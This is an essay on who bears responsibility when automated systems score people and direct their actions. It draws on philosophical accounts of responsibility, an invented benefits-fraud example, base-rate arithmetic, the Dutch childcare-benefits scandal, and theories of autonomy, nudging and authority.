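# Human responsibility when automated systems classify people and direct their actions

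## The systems, the people in the chain, and the meanings of responsibility

In automated classification, a computer uses recorded data to place people into categories or give them scores. A bank's program that grades loan applicants does this, and so does a tax office's program that marks some returns as suspicious. In automated direction, a computer system sets, orders or steers what a person does next, as when a warehouse worker's handset displays the next shelf to empty. Public bodies use such systems widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), computer systems in a number of countries do much of the work of deciding on student loans, social benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns. Many people contribute to each of those decisions. Some wrote the law, some built or bought the software, some check its output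 and some carry out its instructions. When a decision harms someone, it is often unclear which of them has to answer for it, and in what way.

A system both classifies people and directs their actions when a category or score triggers an instruction. The alcohol lock in some cars, for example, measures the alcohol in the driver's breath, classifies the driver as fit or unfit to drive, and blocks the ignition if the driver is unfit. In larger systems, one score can trigger an instruction to an official ("suspend this payment"), a worker ("visit this address before noon"), the person scored ("bring your bank statements by Friday"), or all three at once.

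### A welfare-fraud flag, from data to action

In an invented case, a woman cleans offices on irregular shifts and draws income support to top up her wages. In February a payroll fault delays her pay, and in March her employer pays her for both months together. She has declared her earnings correctly, month by month, as she worked. In April the benefits agency's software flags her for suspected fraud, the agency suspends her payment, and she misses her rent.

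Parliament made the earliest choices behind that flag. It decided what counts as benefit fraud, which government records the agency may combine, and that the agency may stop a payment on suspicion alone. The agency holds the cleaner's declarations, and the tax office records wages by date of payment. Someone at the agency chose to compare the two by calendar month, which made a payroll fault appear as a discrepancy of a full month's pay.

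To build a fraud score, a designer needs past cases labelled as fraud or not fraud. The designer here, a data scientist at a software company, labelled a case as fraud if it had ended in a demand for repayment. That label covers both people who lied and people who misread a form, so the score predicts something closer to "will owe money back" than to "is cheating". He also chose which facts to count. Every claimant starts at 20 points. A mismatch between declared and taxed earnings adds 35, irregular hours add 18, and a change of address within the past year adds 10. All three apply to the cleaner, who moved house in November, so her score is 83.

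The vendor, which employs the designer, chose what to sell and what to tell the buyer. It markets the product as a fraud score and keeps the weights secret. Its manual omits a test in which late wages raised honest claimants' scores.

The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. It chose to buy the product and set the threshold, the score above which it treats a claimant differently, at 80. It picked that number because it had enough investigators for the claims above it, not because of anything about the claimants, but the threshold also determines how many honest people score above it. The agency also chose what happens to claimants above the threshold. The software opens a file headed "suspected undeclared income", recommends suspension, adds the address to a visiting officer's route, and posts a letter that gives the claimant ten days to produce bank statements.

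A reviewer at the agency can approve the suspension or override it. Her screen shows the score and the surplus in March but not the gap in February. She has forty files to clear in an eight-hour day, which gives her twelve minutes for each, and she approves the suspension. The software directs the visiting officer from door to door, so the officer chooses little beyond how to behave on the doorstep and what to write down. The cleaner, who is the person classified, chose to move house and take irregular shifts without knowing that either would count against her. She can now choose only whether to send the statements and whether to appeal.

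Before automation, more of the responsibility lay with the official who met the claimant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing cites Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who studied automation in public administration, for the observation that responsibility has moved from "street-level bureaucrats" to "system-level" ones, the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms. They make their decisions in advance and seldom see the people affected. Trystan Goetze, a philosopher of computing, describes a related loss in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. A student with no credit history can explain herself to a loan adviser in person, but a program can process only the inputs its makers designed it to accept, and the agency's software has no field where a claimant can explain that an employer paid late.

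### Rules, scores, learning systems and agents

The agency could have produced the same flag with a different kind of system, and the choice of system affects what anyone could have foreseen. A fixed rule is a condition that a person has written out in full, such as "flag every claim in which taxed earnings exceed declared earnings by more than a tenth in any month." Anyone who reads the rule can work out beforehand whom it will flag, including the cleaner.

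A statistical score such as the vendor's uses weights that a program estimated from past cases. People chose the inputs and can read the weights if the vendor lets them, but nobody decided that a mismatch should count for 35 points rather than 33. The weights stay fixed until someone issues a new version.

People specify less of how a learning system works. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, call machine-learning systems under-specified because they achieve a goal without explicit instructions for doing so, which leaves more uncertainty about their outputs than with conventional software. Such a system might combine thousands of fields from the agency's records in ways its designer never specified and cannot easily read. It might also readjust each month to the results of the latest investigations, so that the same file scores 83 in April and 71 in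 June. Learning systems are not sharply distinct from statistical scores, since both draw on past cases. The difference lies in how much of the system's working a person can inspect and whether it changes in use.

An agent's user gives it a goal and access to tools, and the software generates the many steps needed to reach the goal. Porter and colleagues point to large language models with access to tools or services, which can pursue complex goals over long periods without supervision. Given the goal "resolve the earnings mismatch", an agent might query the tax records, email the employer, get no reply, draft the suspension and book the visit. The agency would then have no single score or threshold to examine. Its staff would have chosen the goal, the permissions, and the points (if any) at which the software must wait for a person.

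In computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "autonomous" tends to mean that a system can perform complex tasks on its own, for extended periods, in unpredictable surroundings. Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by reasons one accepts. A program that suspends payments overnight, unattended, has a good deal of autonomy in the engineering sense but, on the prevailing view, no personal autonomy. Porter and colleagues base that view on the claim that AI systems are not voluntary actors, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Such systems can therefore have tasks, but no moral or legal duties. The paper writes a machine's output as "decision*" to distinguish it from a person's decision.

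### What "responsible" can mean

Who is responsible for the cleaner's missed rent depends on what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated several senses of the word with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes and annotates in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, which is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. He himself held the winter storms responsible, and a storm can be responsible in the causal sense, though it can't be legally liable. His doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacities of a normal adult. A criminal court found him responsible for negligent conduct, and a civil court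 found him responsible for the loss of life and property. Both are forms of legal liability. He is still alive, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Boxer also notes Hart's remark that saying a living person *was* responsible for a loss reports a cause, while saying she *is* responsible reports something she still has to bear.

Philosophers since Hart have divided moral responsibility further. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses her own character or choice. She is answerable for it when she owes the people affected an explanation of her reasons, and accountable when she is open to blame, sanction or a demand for repair. This three-way division comes from David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), though his tests for each are narrower. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains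 that in it attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgment, and accountability her regard for others. A person can be responsible in one sense but not another. Shoemaker thinks that we may fittingly despise a psychopath for his cruelty, so the cruelty is attributable to him, but that he is not answerable for ignoring other people's interests because he cannot see them as reasons.

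The difference between having to answer for an action and deserving blame for it matters more for automated decisions, and it does not depend on unusual psychology. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a driver who has run into his neighbour's parked car. The neighbour may demand an explanation at once, and can criticise the driver if he shrugs and walks off. Whether the neighbour may then blame him for the collision depends on his answer. The neighbour should not blame him if he swerved to avoid a small boy, but may if he swerved to avoid a snail. Duff calls this second stage liability, in both morals and law. Legal liability in the stricter sense is a duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can fall on someone who did nothing morally wrong.

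In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) describes basic responsibility as the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself as a rational being, through justification or excuse. He thinks Hart tied it too closely to blame and punishment.

Smith (2012) argues, in a reply to Shoemaker also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She treats his accountability as answerability for violating an obligation to others, and denies that his attributability is a form of responsibility. She may be right, but that would change little here, because she also holds that being answerable for an act does not by itself expose a person to any particular criticism. Whether criticism is warranted depends on whether the act broke a moral norm. So on Smith's account too, someone can owe the cleaner an explanation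 without deserving her anger.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually require control and knowledge before they blame anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that, on the usual view, each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient. Duff gives the example of a guest who knocks over a Ming vase. The guest is not to blame if a child rushing down the hall knocked him into it, because he had no control, or if someone had just put the vase behind the door he opened, because he could not have been expected to know. In both cases he still at least partly caused the breakage. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the same two conditions at the core of Hart's argument, as a capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action and a capacity to direct one's own behaviour,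 and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

Philosophers disagree about what control is. Some ask whether the person could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who ask whether the mental process that led to the act was the person's own and responsive to reasons. On their test, a reviewer had control over her approval if she would have released the payment on seeing the gap in February. A reviewer who would have pressed the same key whatever the file contained is a harder case. She may have had little control at that moment and still be to blame for letting her checking become a reflex.

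The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the epistemic condition divides knowledge into awareness of what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives. Some philosophers think responsibility requires foreseeing the kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to foresee that someone might be harmed. The difference matters for the designer, who never imagined a cleaner with a landlord but could surely foresee that wrong flags would cost honest people money.

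Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for it, such as an employee who throws away the operating booklet unread. A reviewer is to blame for not understanding late wages if she skipped the agency's training on them, but not if the agency never offered any. Software can also keep diligent people ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing gives the example of American judges who relied on risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the program calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. There is a separate dispute over whether some harms leave a so-called responsibility gap, in which nobody meets both conditions.

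### The senses applied to the flag

The cleaner herself helped cause her payment to stop. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Her house move passes this test, because without its 10 points she scores 73 and the software raises no flag. Nobody would blame her for moving. Causal responsibility in this sense is easy to bear, and the payroll fault, the matching by calendar month and the designer's weights also bear it.

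Role-responsibility falls most plainly on the reviewer, whose job is to catch wrong flags. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, appropriate to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Suppose the agency's handbook requires her to telephone the employer about every mismatch. She probably cannot do that with twelve minutes a file, in which case her failure to call reflects a flaw in the handbook more than in her work.

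The threshold of 80 is attributable to the agency's director. Nobody forced it on him, he understood that a lower threshold would mean more suspensions, and his choice reflects how he weighed lost money against the risk to honest claimants. Attributing the choice to him does not imply that it was a bad one, since he may have weighed the two well.

The reviewer approved the suspension, so she is answerable for it. She owes the cleaner her reasons, much as the driver owes his neighbour an explanation, and they may be good ones: the tax record showed double pay in March, and her screen did not show that February was empty. Goetze points out that people who suspect a biased or mistaken decision can question a human adviser and, if the answer is poor, go to a supervisor or regulator. They probably cannot question a program unless its makers provided for this. If the reviewer gives only the score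 as her reason, the cleaner learns nothing except that she scored 83.

The vendor's product manager is the clearest candidate for accountability. Suppose she had read the test on late wages and chose to leave it out of the manual to protect the sale. She would have had both knowledge and control, and would have fallen short of the care she owed the people her product would score. The cleaner may blame her and demand an apology, but whether the cleaner could sue is less certain. Porter and colleagues note that contractual duties run between the contracting parties with few exceptions, so the cleaner would probably have to persuade a court that the vendor owed her a separate duty of care.

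The agency bears the liability. If the statute obliges it to repay with interest whatever it wrongly withheld, it owes her the money even if all its employees acted with care. An employer may also have to pay for an employee's wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that a party can bear vicarious responsibility without contributing causally, whereas Porter and colleagues list causation among the necessary conditions of liability. The two statements are compatible if the required causation can be someone else's.

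The visiting officer has a role and a very small causal part, and he does not know why the address is on his route. So far there is nothing to blame him for. But if the cleaner shows him her payslips at the door, he knows something the reviewer does not, and the cleaner could fairly blame him if he leaves them out of his report.

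## Classifying people: what a score says and when it wrongs someone

The cleaner's score of 83 is the sum of points for features she shares with other people, and it means little until someone looks up what happened to earlier claimants with similar scores. Suppose that 15 of every 100 claimants who scored between 80 and 85 received a demand for repayment. Her score places her in that group, which statisticians call a reference class. Even if the figure is accurate, nobody knows yet whether she is one of the 15 or one of the 85, because nobody has checked her case.

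She also belongs to many groups. The rate of cheating might be 12 in 100 among all claimants with irregular hours and 1 in 100 among claimants whose employers paid two months' wages together. Nothing about the cleaner makes either figure her real probability of having cheated. The designer picked her group when he chose which facts to count, and he left out late wages.

### What moving the threshold does

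Suppose an agency uses software to score 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1 percent, or 10,000, are committing fraud. Two rates describe the software's accuracy at a given threshold: sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claimants it flags, and specificity, the share of honest claimants it does not flag. At 90 percent sensitivity, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claimants. At 95 percent specificity, it also flags 5 percent of the 990,000 honest claimants, or 49,500 people. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or 15.4 percent, are correct. An official who knows that the software catches 90 percent of fraudulent claimants may mistake that figure for the chance that a flagged claimant is committing fraud.

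If the agency raises the threshold, the same software might reach 60 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Frauds missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15.4% | 37.7% |

In general, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is the proportion of claimants who are cheating. This share depends heavily on *p*. If 5 percent of claimants were cheating, 48.6 percent of flags at the lower threshold would be correct, with no change to the software. A vendor's test on a population with a lot of fraud is therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in a mostly honest one.

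The higher threshold avoids falsely accusing 39,600 honest people but misses 3,000 more frauds. Someone who prefers the lower threshold accepts about 13 more false accusations for each additional fraud caught. Only 7 percent of the 42,600 people who score between the two thresholds are cheating, so the case for suspecting them is weaker than the overall figure suggests.

Statistics can't settle whether that trade-off is fair, partly because the harm to honest claimants depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag leads to a ten-minute phone call, the lower threshold takes up 8,250 hours of honest claimants' time, but if it leads to a suspended payment, 49,500 honest people may miss their rent. Whoever sets the threshold and decides what follows from crossing it chooses between these outcomes and has to answer for the choice. The director in the invented case stopped at 80 because of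 the number of investigators, but that doesn't justify the burden on an honest claimant who scores above the threshold.

### The demand for individual treatment

The cleaner might accept all of this arithmetic and still think that the agency had no business judging her by it. *Differences That Make a Difference*, an essay on computational profiling, describes a similar complaint from a well-qualified young woman whose prospective employer expects women to leave jobs to raise children. She has never considered leaving, and she tells him, "Don't judge me by my group!" The essay adds that such statistical discrimination is much older than computers. Her objection has roughly this form:

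1. People with power over someone ought to treat her as an individual.
2. Treating her as an individual means judging her by facts about her, and not by how other people have behaved.
3. A score judges her by how other people with the same recorded features have behaved.
4. So an organisation that acts on the score wrongs her, even if the score is accurate.

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejects the second premise because he thinks all judgment generalises. A reviewer who telephones the cleaner's employer and believes his account of the payroll fault relies on her experience that employers usually tell the truth about such things. If she looks at a payslip instead, she relies on forged payslips being rare. An airline generalises openly when it retires its pilots at a fixed age, and a doctor who examines each pilot still generalises from what similar test results meant in earlier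 patients. Schauer therefore thinks the useful questions are whether a generalisation has good evidence behind it and whether a more precise one is worth its cost.

Schauer seems right about the second premise as stated, but it has better versions. The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information about her that we can reasonably get. This standard permits statistics, but the agency still fails it, since the tax office held the record of the cleaner's empty February and the reviewer's screen omitted it. The drawback is that an agency could meet the standard more fully by reading claimants' bank statements and tracking their phones, which is not what people are asking for when they complain that they weren't treated as individuals.

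Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, starts from personal autonomy instead. He agrees that we can generalise about people and still treat them as individuals, provided we respect them as people who shape their own lives. To do this, we should give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how a person has used her autonomy, and we should not judge her choices in a way that belittles her capacity to make them. The cleaner's record of declaring her earnings correctly month after month is such evidence, and the score gives it no weight. Eidelson later applied the idea to American constitutional law in the *Yale Law Journal*, where he observes that the Supreme Court has said almost nothing about what treating someone "as an individual" means. Religious critics of scoring also ask for mercy and the hope that people change, which no record of past conduct can supply.

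Both revisions narrow the cleaner's original objection. The agency wrongs her if it acts on the score while ignoring better evidence available to it, and wrongs her more seriously if that evidence concerns her own conduct. If the score is accurate, grouping her with others does not by itself wrong her.

### Proof by numbers alone

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a puzzle in 1977 that poses a problem for every side in this dispute. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organisers sue John, one of the spectators. The probability that he did not pay is 501 in 1,000, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. Yet few people think the court should find against him. On the same evidence, the organisers could win against all thousand spectators,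 including the 499 who paid.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70 percent of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company runs 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the eyewitness testimony but are reluctant to rely on the market share. Since the odds are the same, low probability can't be what is wrong with the market-share case.

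Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with the right causal connection to the alleged fact. A witness says "blue" because the bus was blue, while the company's market share has nothing to do with which bus was there that day. Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by whether the evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different had the fact been different (this is unrelated to the software's 90 percent sensitivity). Had the bus belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have called it blue, but Blue Bus would still have run 70 percent of the buses.

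On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, John has no complaint, because the court used all the information it could reasonably get. Eidelson's account does better, because a court that infers John's conduct from the crowd's ignores that he made his own decision at the fence. But people feel the same reluctance about the bus case, where the defendant is a company and nobody's autonomy is at stake. Sensitivity accounts for both cases, and it also provides a distinction missing from Schauer's reply. The witness's testimony and the company's market share both support a generalisation, but only the testimony depends on what actually happened.

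It is harder to say why a court should care about sensitivity. A court that rejects evidence that is 70 percent reliable may make more mistakes. In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, the same three scholars recall that their 2012 explanation was not meant to be enough to justify the law's practice, and they warn against making a fetish of knowledge. Enoch and Fisher's *Sense and "Sensitivity"* connects sensitivity with incentives. If courts convicted spectators on the head count, John would face the same verdict whether he paid or climbed, so the law would give him no reason to pay.

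The cleaner's score mixes the two kinds of evidence. The 35 points for mismatched earnings are fairly sensitive, because a claimant who declares everything usually has matching records, and hers failed to match only because of a payroll fault. The 28 points for irregular hours and a house move are like the head count, because she would have had them whether or not she cheated. Without them she scores 55, well below the threshold. The flag is right 15.4 percent of the time, which is far below even the 50.1 percent against John.

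Such a flag can still be a good reason to open a file. Few people mind if a tax inspector uses statistics to decide whose books to check, because a check takes only some of an honest taxpayer's time and can produce evidence about her in particular. An agency that suspends a claimant's payment before checking treats the flag as though the check had already taken place, even if the claimant has a legal right to contest the suspension.

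### How categories change people and scores confirm themselves

The arithmetic so far has left out how claimants may change when the agency sorts them. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people often do change when they are classified. Calling something a quark makes no difference to the quark, but people can learn what others call them, and institutions treat them accordingly. People may adopt the category, resist it or hide from it. As their behaviour changes, experts have to revise what they know about people of that kind. Hacking called this the looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality. The early patients of the 1970s reported two or three personalities, while later patients, who knew from therapists and television what the diagnosis involved, reported many more.

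A benefits agency can produce the same effect. After the suspension, the cleaner may turn down irregular shifts or stop claiming money she is entitled to. She may also put off reporting her next change of address because the last one seems to have got her into trouble. The delay would be a real breach of the rules, and the agency would have helped cause it.

A score can also appear to be confirmed by the records it helps produce, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose an agency has overpaid 2 percent of the 10,000 claimants in each of two districts. Its staff check 1,000 files in the north and find 20 overpayments, and check 250 in the south and find 5. A program that counts recorded cases now rates the north as four times as risky. If the agency divides its next 1,250 checks in proportion to these ratings, it again makes 1,000 in the north and finds 20 overpayments there and 5 in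 the south. This can repeat indefinitely, with results that appear to support the program. An analyst could find the error by dividing cases by checks, which gives 2 percent in both districts. In practice, staff also choose the most suspicious files within each district, so the agency would need to check some files at random as well.

Sometimes a flag produces the evidence that supports it. If the cleaner loses her flat over the missed rent, she has to move, and the 10 points for a recent change of address stay on her file. If she doesn't send her bank statements within ten days, perhaps because the letter went to the old flat, the agency demands its money back, and the designer's method labels her a fraud in the data used to train the next version of the score.

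### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. It pays in advance and checks afterwards, so parents who make a mistake on a form can end up owing money. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the office began to focus on fighting fraud from 2011, partly because of political choices. This focus intensified after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. For years the office also reclaimed a full year's allowance from parents who could not prove that they had paid all of their own share, and the highest administrative court upheld this practice until 2019.

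In 2013 the office introduced a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits. The office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), describes how it worked. From April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored new claims and changes to existing ones each month before the payments went out, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The model never decided anyone's entitlement. During the review, new claimants waited for their money, while existing claimants kept receiving the old amount. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators and was trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims.

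One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this unlawful, because the office could have used less intrusive data, and discriminatory, because nothing justified the distinction. It found the same of the office's use of nationality to search for organised fraud, and found that the office had no right to keep the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it held no such data and did not select people by nationality. Two years later the office's director admitted that this was wrong or incomplete.

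A second indicator, based on the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses the word "proxy" for a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected one. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), Amnesty also found that the authority had not assessed the human rights risks before it started using the model.

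The model selected almost 93,000 claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. This rate does not show that the model was accurate, because a reduction did not mean fraud and did not always follow from evidence of a mistake. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy noted that the model was originally meant to find errors and that officials confused errors with fraud. In a sample of 600 childcare claims that the model had selected, staff wrote to 448 people for information and 221 did not reply in full. Only 71 of those 221 got a reminder, and the office cut or stopped the benefit of the others without sending one. The researchers chose the sample by outcome, so its proportions don't carry over to all claims, but it shows how a failure to reply could be recorded as a correct prediction.

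The study found no sign that staff treated people more harshly after selection by the model than after other kinds of check. They did phone people somewhat more often, in 140 of 1,200 cases against 83 of 1,200. They also more often marked the person for special treatment in future, though the mark seldom led to anything. Two outside professors validated the sample. But the study only compared one set of checks with another. It did not examine whether the selection was justified or the individual decisions were right, so it does not rule out that staff treated everyone harshly. The tax authority's blacklist also fed into the model. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, being on the list raised a person's childcare risk score.

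It is therefore fair to ask how much of the scandal was due to the model. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected for either benefit, about 5,500 are officially recognised victims, roughly one in eight of all victims now recognised. Most victims were harmed in some other way. The inquiry's report, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), puts first among its detailed conclusions the wrong choices that people made in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending the law. It also criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias. The model's scores might have done little damage if they had sent files to patient officials with a sensible rule, but they sent people to an office that, as the government itself later said, applied the law too strictly.

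Official criticism had begun in 2017, when the national ombudsman called the office's approach disproportionately harsh. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the authority still had the second nationalities of 1.4 million citizens on file in 2018, four years after it should have deleted them. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* reports that in May 2026 a state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop large-scale profiling for fraud.

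There is no agreed number of victims. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that 26,000 families were falsely accused between 2005 and 2019. About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government has recognised over 43,000 of them as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that at least 20,000 of those recognised did not qualify. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), which summarises the NRC report, adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, that this delayed help for real victims, and that the ministry will not reclaim the money. The redress scheme also had a threshold problem, but it erred by compensating people who did not qualify rather than by accusing innocent families.

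Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) reported in February that every recognised parent had had a full assessment and receives at least €30,000. It also counted about 7,400 pending objections. Compensation for further losses, such as a house or a job, is much slower. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that by March about 19,000 parents had asked for it and 3,300 had received it. One commission would have needed another 15 years to clear its queue of 9,000, so the government asked those parents to choose a faster route. Most parents chose an independent foundation, and according to IamExpat the responsible minister has told it to raise its monthly target from 300 files to 675. In September, Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported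 that the minister had to intervene again to keep it possible to finish by the end of 2027, as planned.

On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one victim. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in a parliamentary question, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, from the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, gives the details. The office had reclaimed, offset or withheld over €200,000 from the mother across eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It deducted the debts from her other benefits, and a wage seizure left her €1,359 a month out of a gross €3,718. By her account, which the State did not dispute, she lost her home twice. The court held that the childcare rules protect only the parent who claims, but that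 the State could have foreseen how such debts would affect a whole family and gave too little weight to the children's interests. It called the family's case exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

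## Directing people: autonomy, authority and acting on a machine's instruction

The visiting officer in the invented benefits case goes to whatever address his route shows, and a warehouse worker walks to whichever shelf her handset displays. Both act on decisions they did not make. How far they must answer for their actions depends on whether they have good reason to follow the system and on what they would lose by refusing.

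### Three accounts of personal autonomy

Immanuel Kant, who made autonomy central to ethics in the 1780s, held that a person's will is autonomous when she acts on a principle that she could, as a reasoning being, want everyone to follow. This is a stricter standard than doing as she likes. Modern Kantians infer that anyone who wants a person's cooperation should give her reasons that she can assess and reject. A worker whose handset displays only a shelf number gets no such reasons from it, though her employer may have explained the arrangement when it hired her.

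The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomous people are part authors of their own lives. They need the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide only things like when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The man makes choices all day but is not autonomous, because he lacks an adequate range of options. Since Raz is concerned with a whole life, however, a person can autonomously take a job that leaves her few choices during a shift.

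Relational theorists, whose work Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), stress that people develop and keep the capacity to govern themselves through their relations with others. Marina Oshana goes further and holds that people under another's power lack autonomy even if they are content.

The theories differ on the case of a delivery driver who likes having an app plan her day, but whose account the platform can close without explanation. Oshana would say that she lacks autonomy because the platform has this power over her. Raz's answer would depend on what other work she could find, while a Kantian would ask whether she can learn the platform's reasons and dispute them.

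### Advice, nudges, threats and commands

A platform that wants this driver to keep working on a wet Friday evening can advise her that fares near the station usually rise after ten, and let her decide. It can also nudge her, for example by offering the next trip before the current one ends. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much.

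Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that when a driver tried to log off, Uber told him he was $10 short of earning $330, an arbitrary target. Uber sent the message openly but was less open about its purpose, which puts the message near the border between a nudge and manipulation.

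If a platform threatens to suspend a driver unless she accepts the next trip, it coerces her. A command differs from a threat because whoever gives it claims a right to be obeyed. Hart called the reason a command gives "content-independent", meaning that the person should act because of who told her to, whatever the instruction is. An employer's instruction is usually a command backed by at least an implicit threat.

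The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for steering that a computer system continually adapts to the individual. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer the same way. A hypernudging system uses data about one person, records how she responds and adjusts what she sees next. A platform's software might find that one driver stays online to reach an earnings target and another stays online for a short trip towards home.

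This is still a nudge in form, since the driver can log off. But she can't compare her screen with other drivers' screens, and the software can find her weak points by trial and error even if no one at the company looked for them. One test is whether the steering would still work if the platform told her what it was doing. Rerouting her around a traffic jam would still work, but an earnings target picked because she has never been able to stop just short of one probably would not, so the target is better classed as manipulation.

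### When an instruction binds

Raz also argued that one party's instructions normally bind another person if she would conform better to the reasons she already has by following them than by weighing those reasons herself. The instructions should therefore rest on reasons that apply to her, and they replace her own weighing of those reasons instead of adding one more consideration to it. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator defeat the purpose if they reargue the case after his ruling and obey only if they agree. Raz later added the condition that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself, so nobody has authority over whom the driver marries, however good their predictions.

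People resist the claim about replacement most often, because accepting it seems to mean ignoring what they know. A hospital example supports the claim. Suppose a dosing protocol gives the right dose for 95 of 100 patients, and a nurse relying on her own judgment would get 90 right. The two doses differ for 11 patients, and the protocol's is right for eight of them and the nurse's for three. If she follows her own judgment whenever they differ, she gives eight wrong doses and avoids three.

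She can do better than blind obedience if some of the protocol's errors are visible. Suppose two of her three patients have kidney disease, which is on their charts but which the protocol doesn't consider. If she departs from the protocol only for those two, she gets 97 right. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. The sum of a long column of whole numbers may be far off without anyone noticing, but if it includes a fraction, it is clearly wrong, even if the error is small. He left open whether a clear mistake cancels an authority's claim to obedience, but pointed out that such an exception would be workable because people can spot a clear mistake without redoing the calculation.

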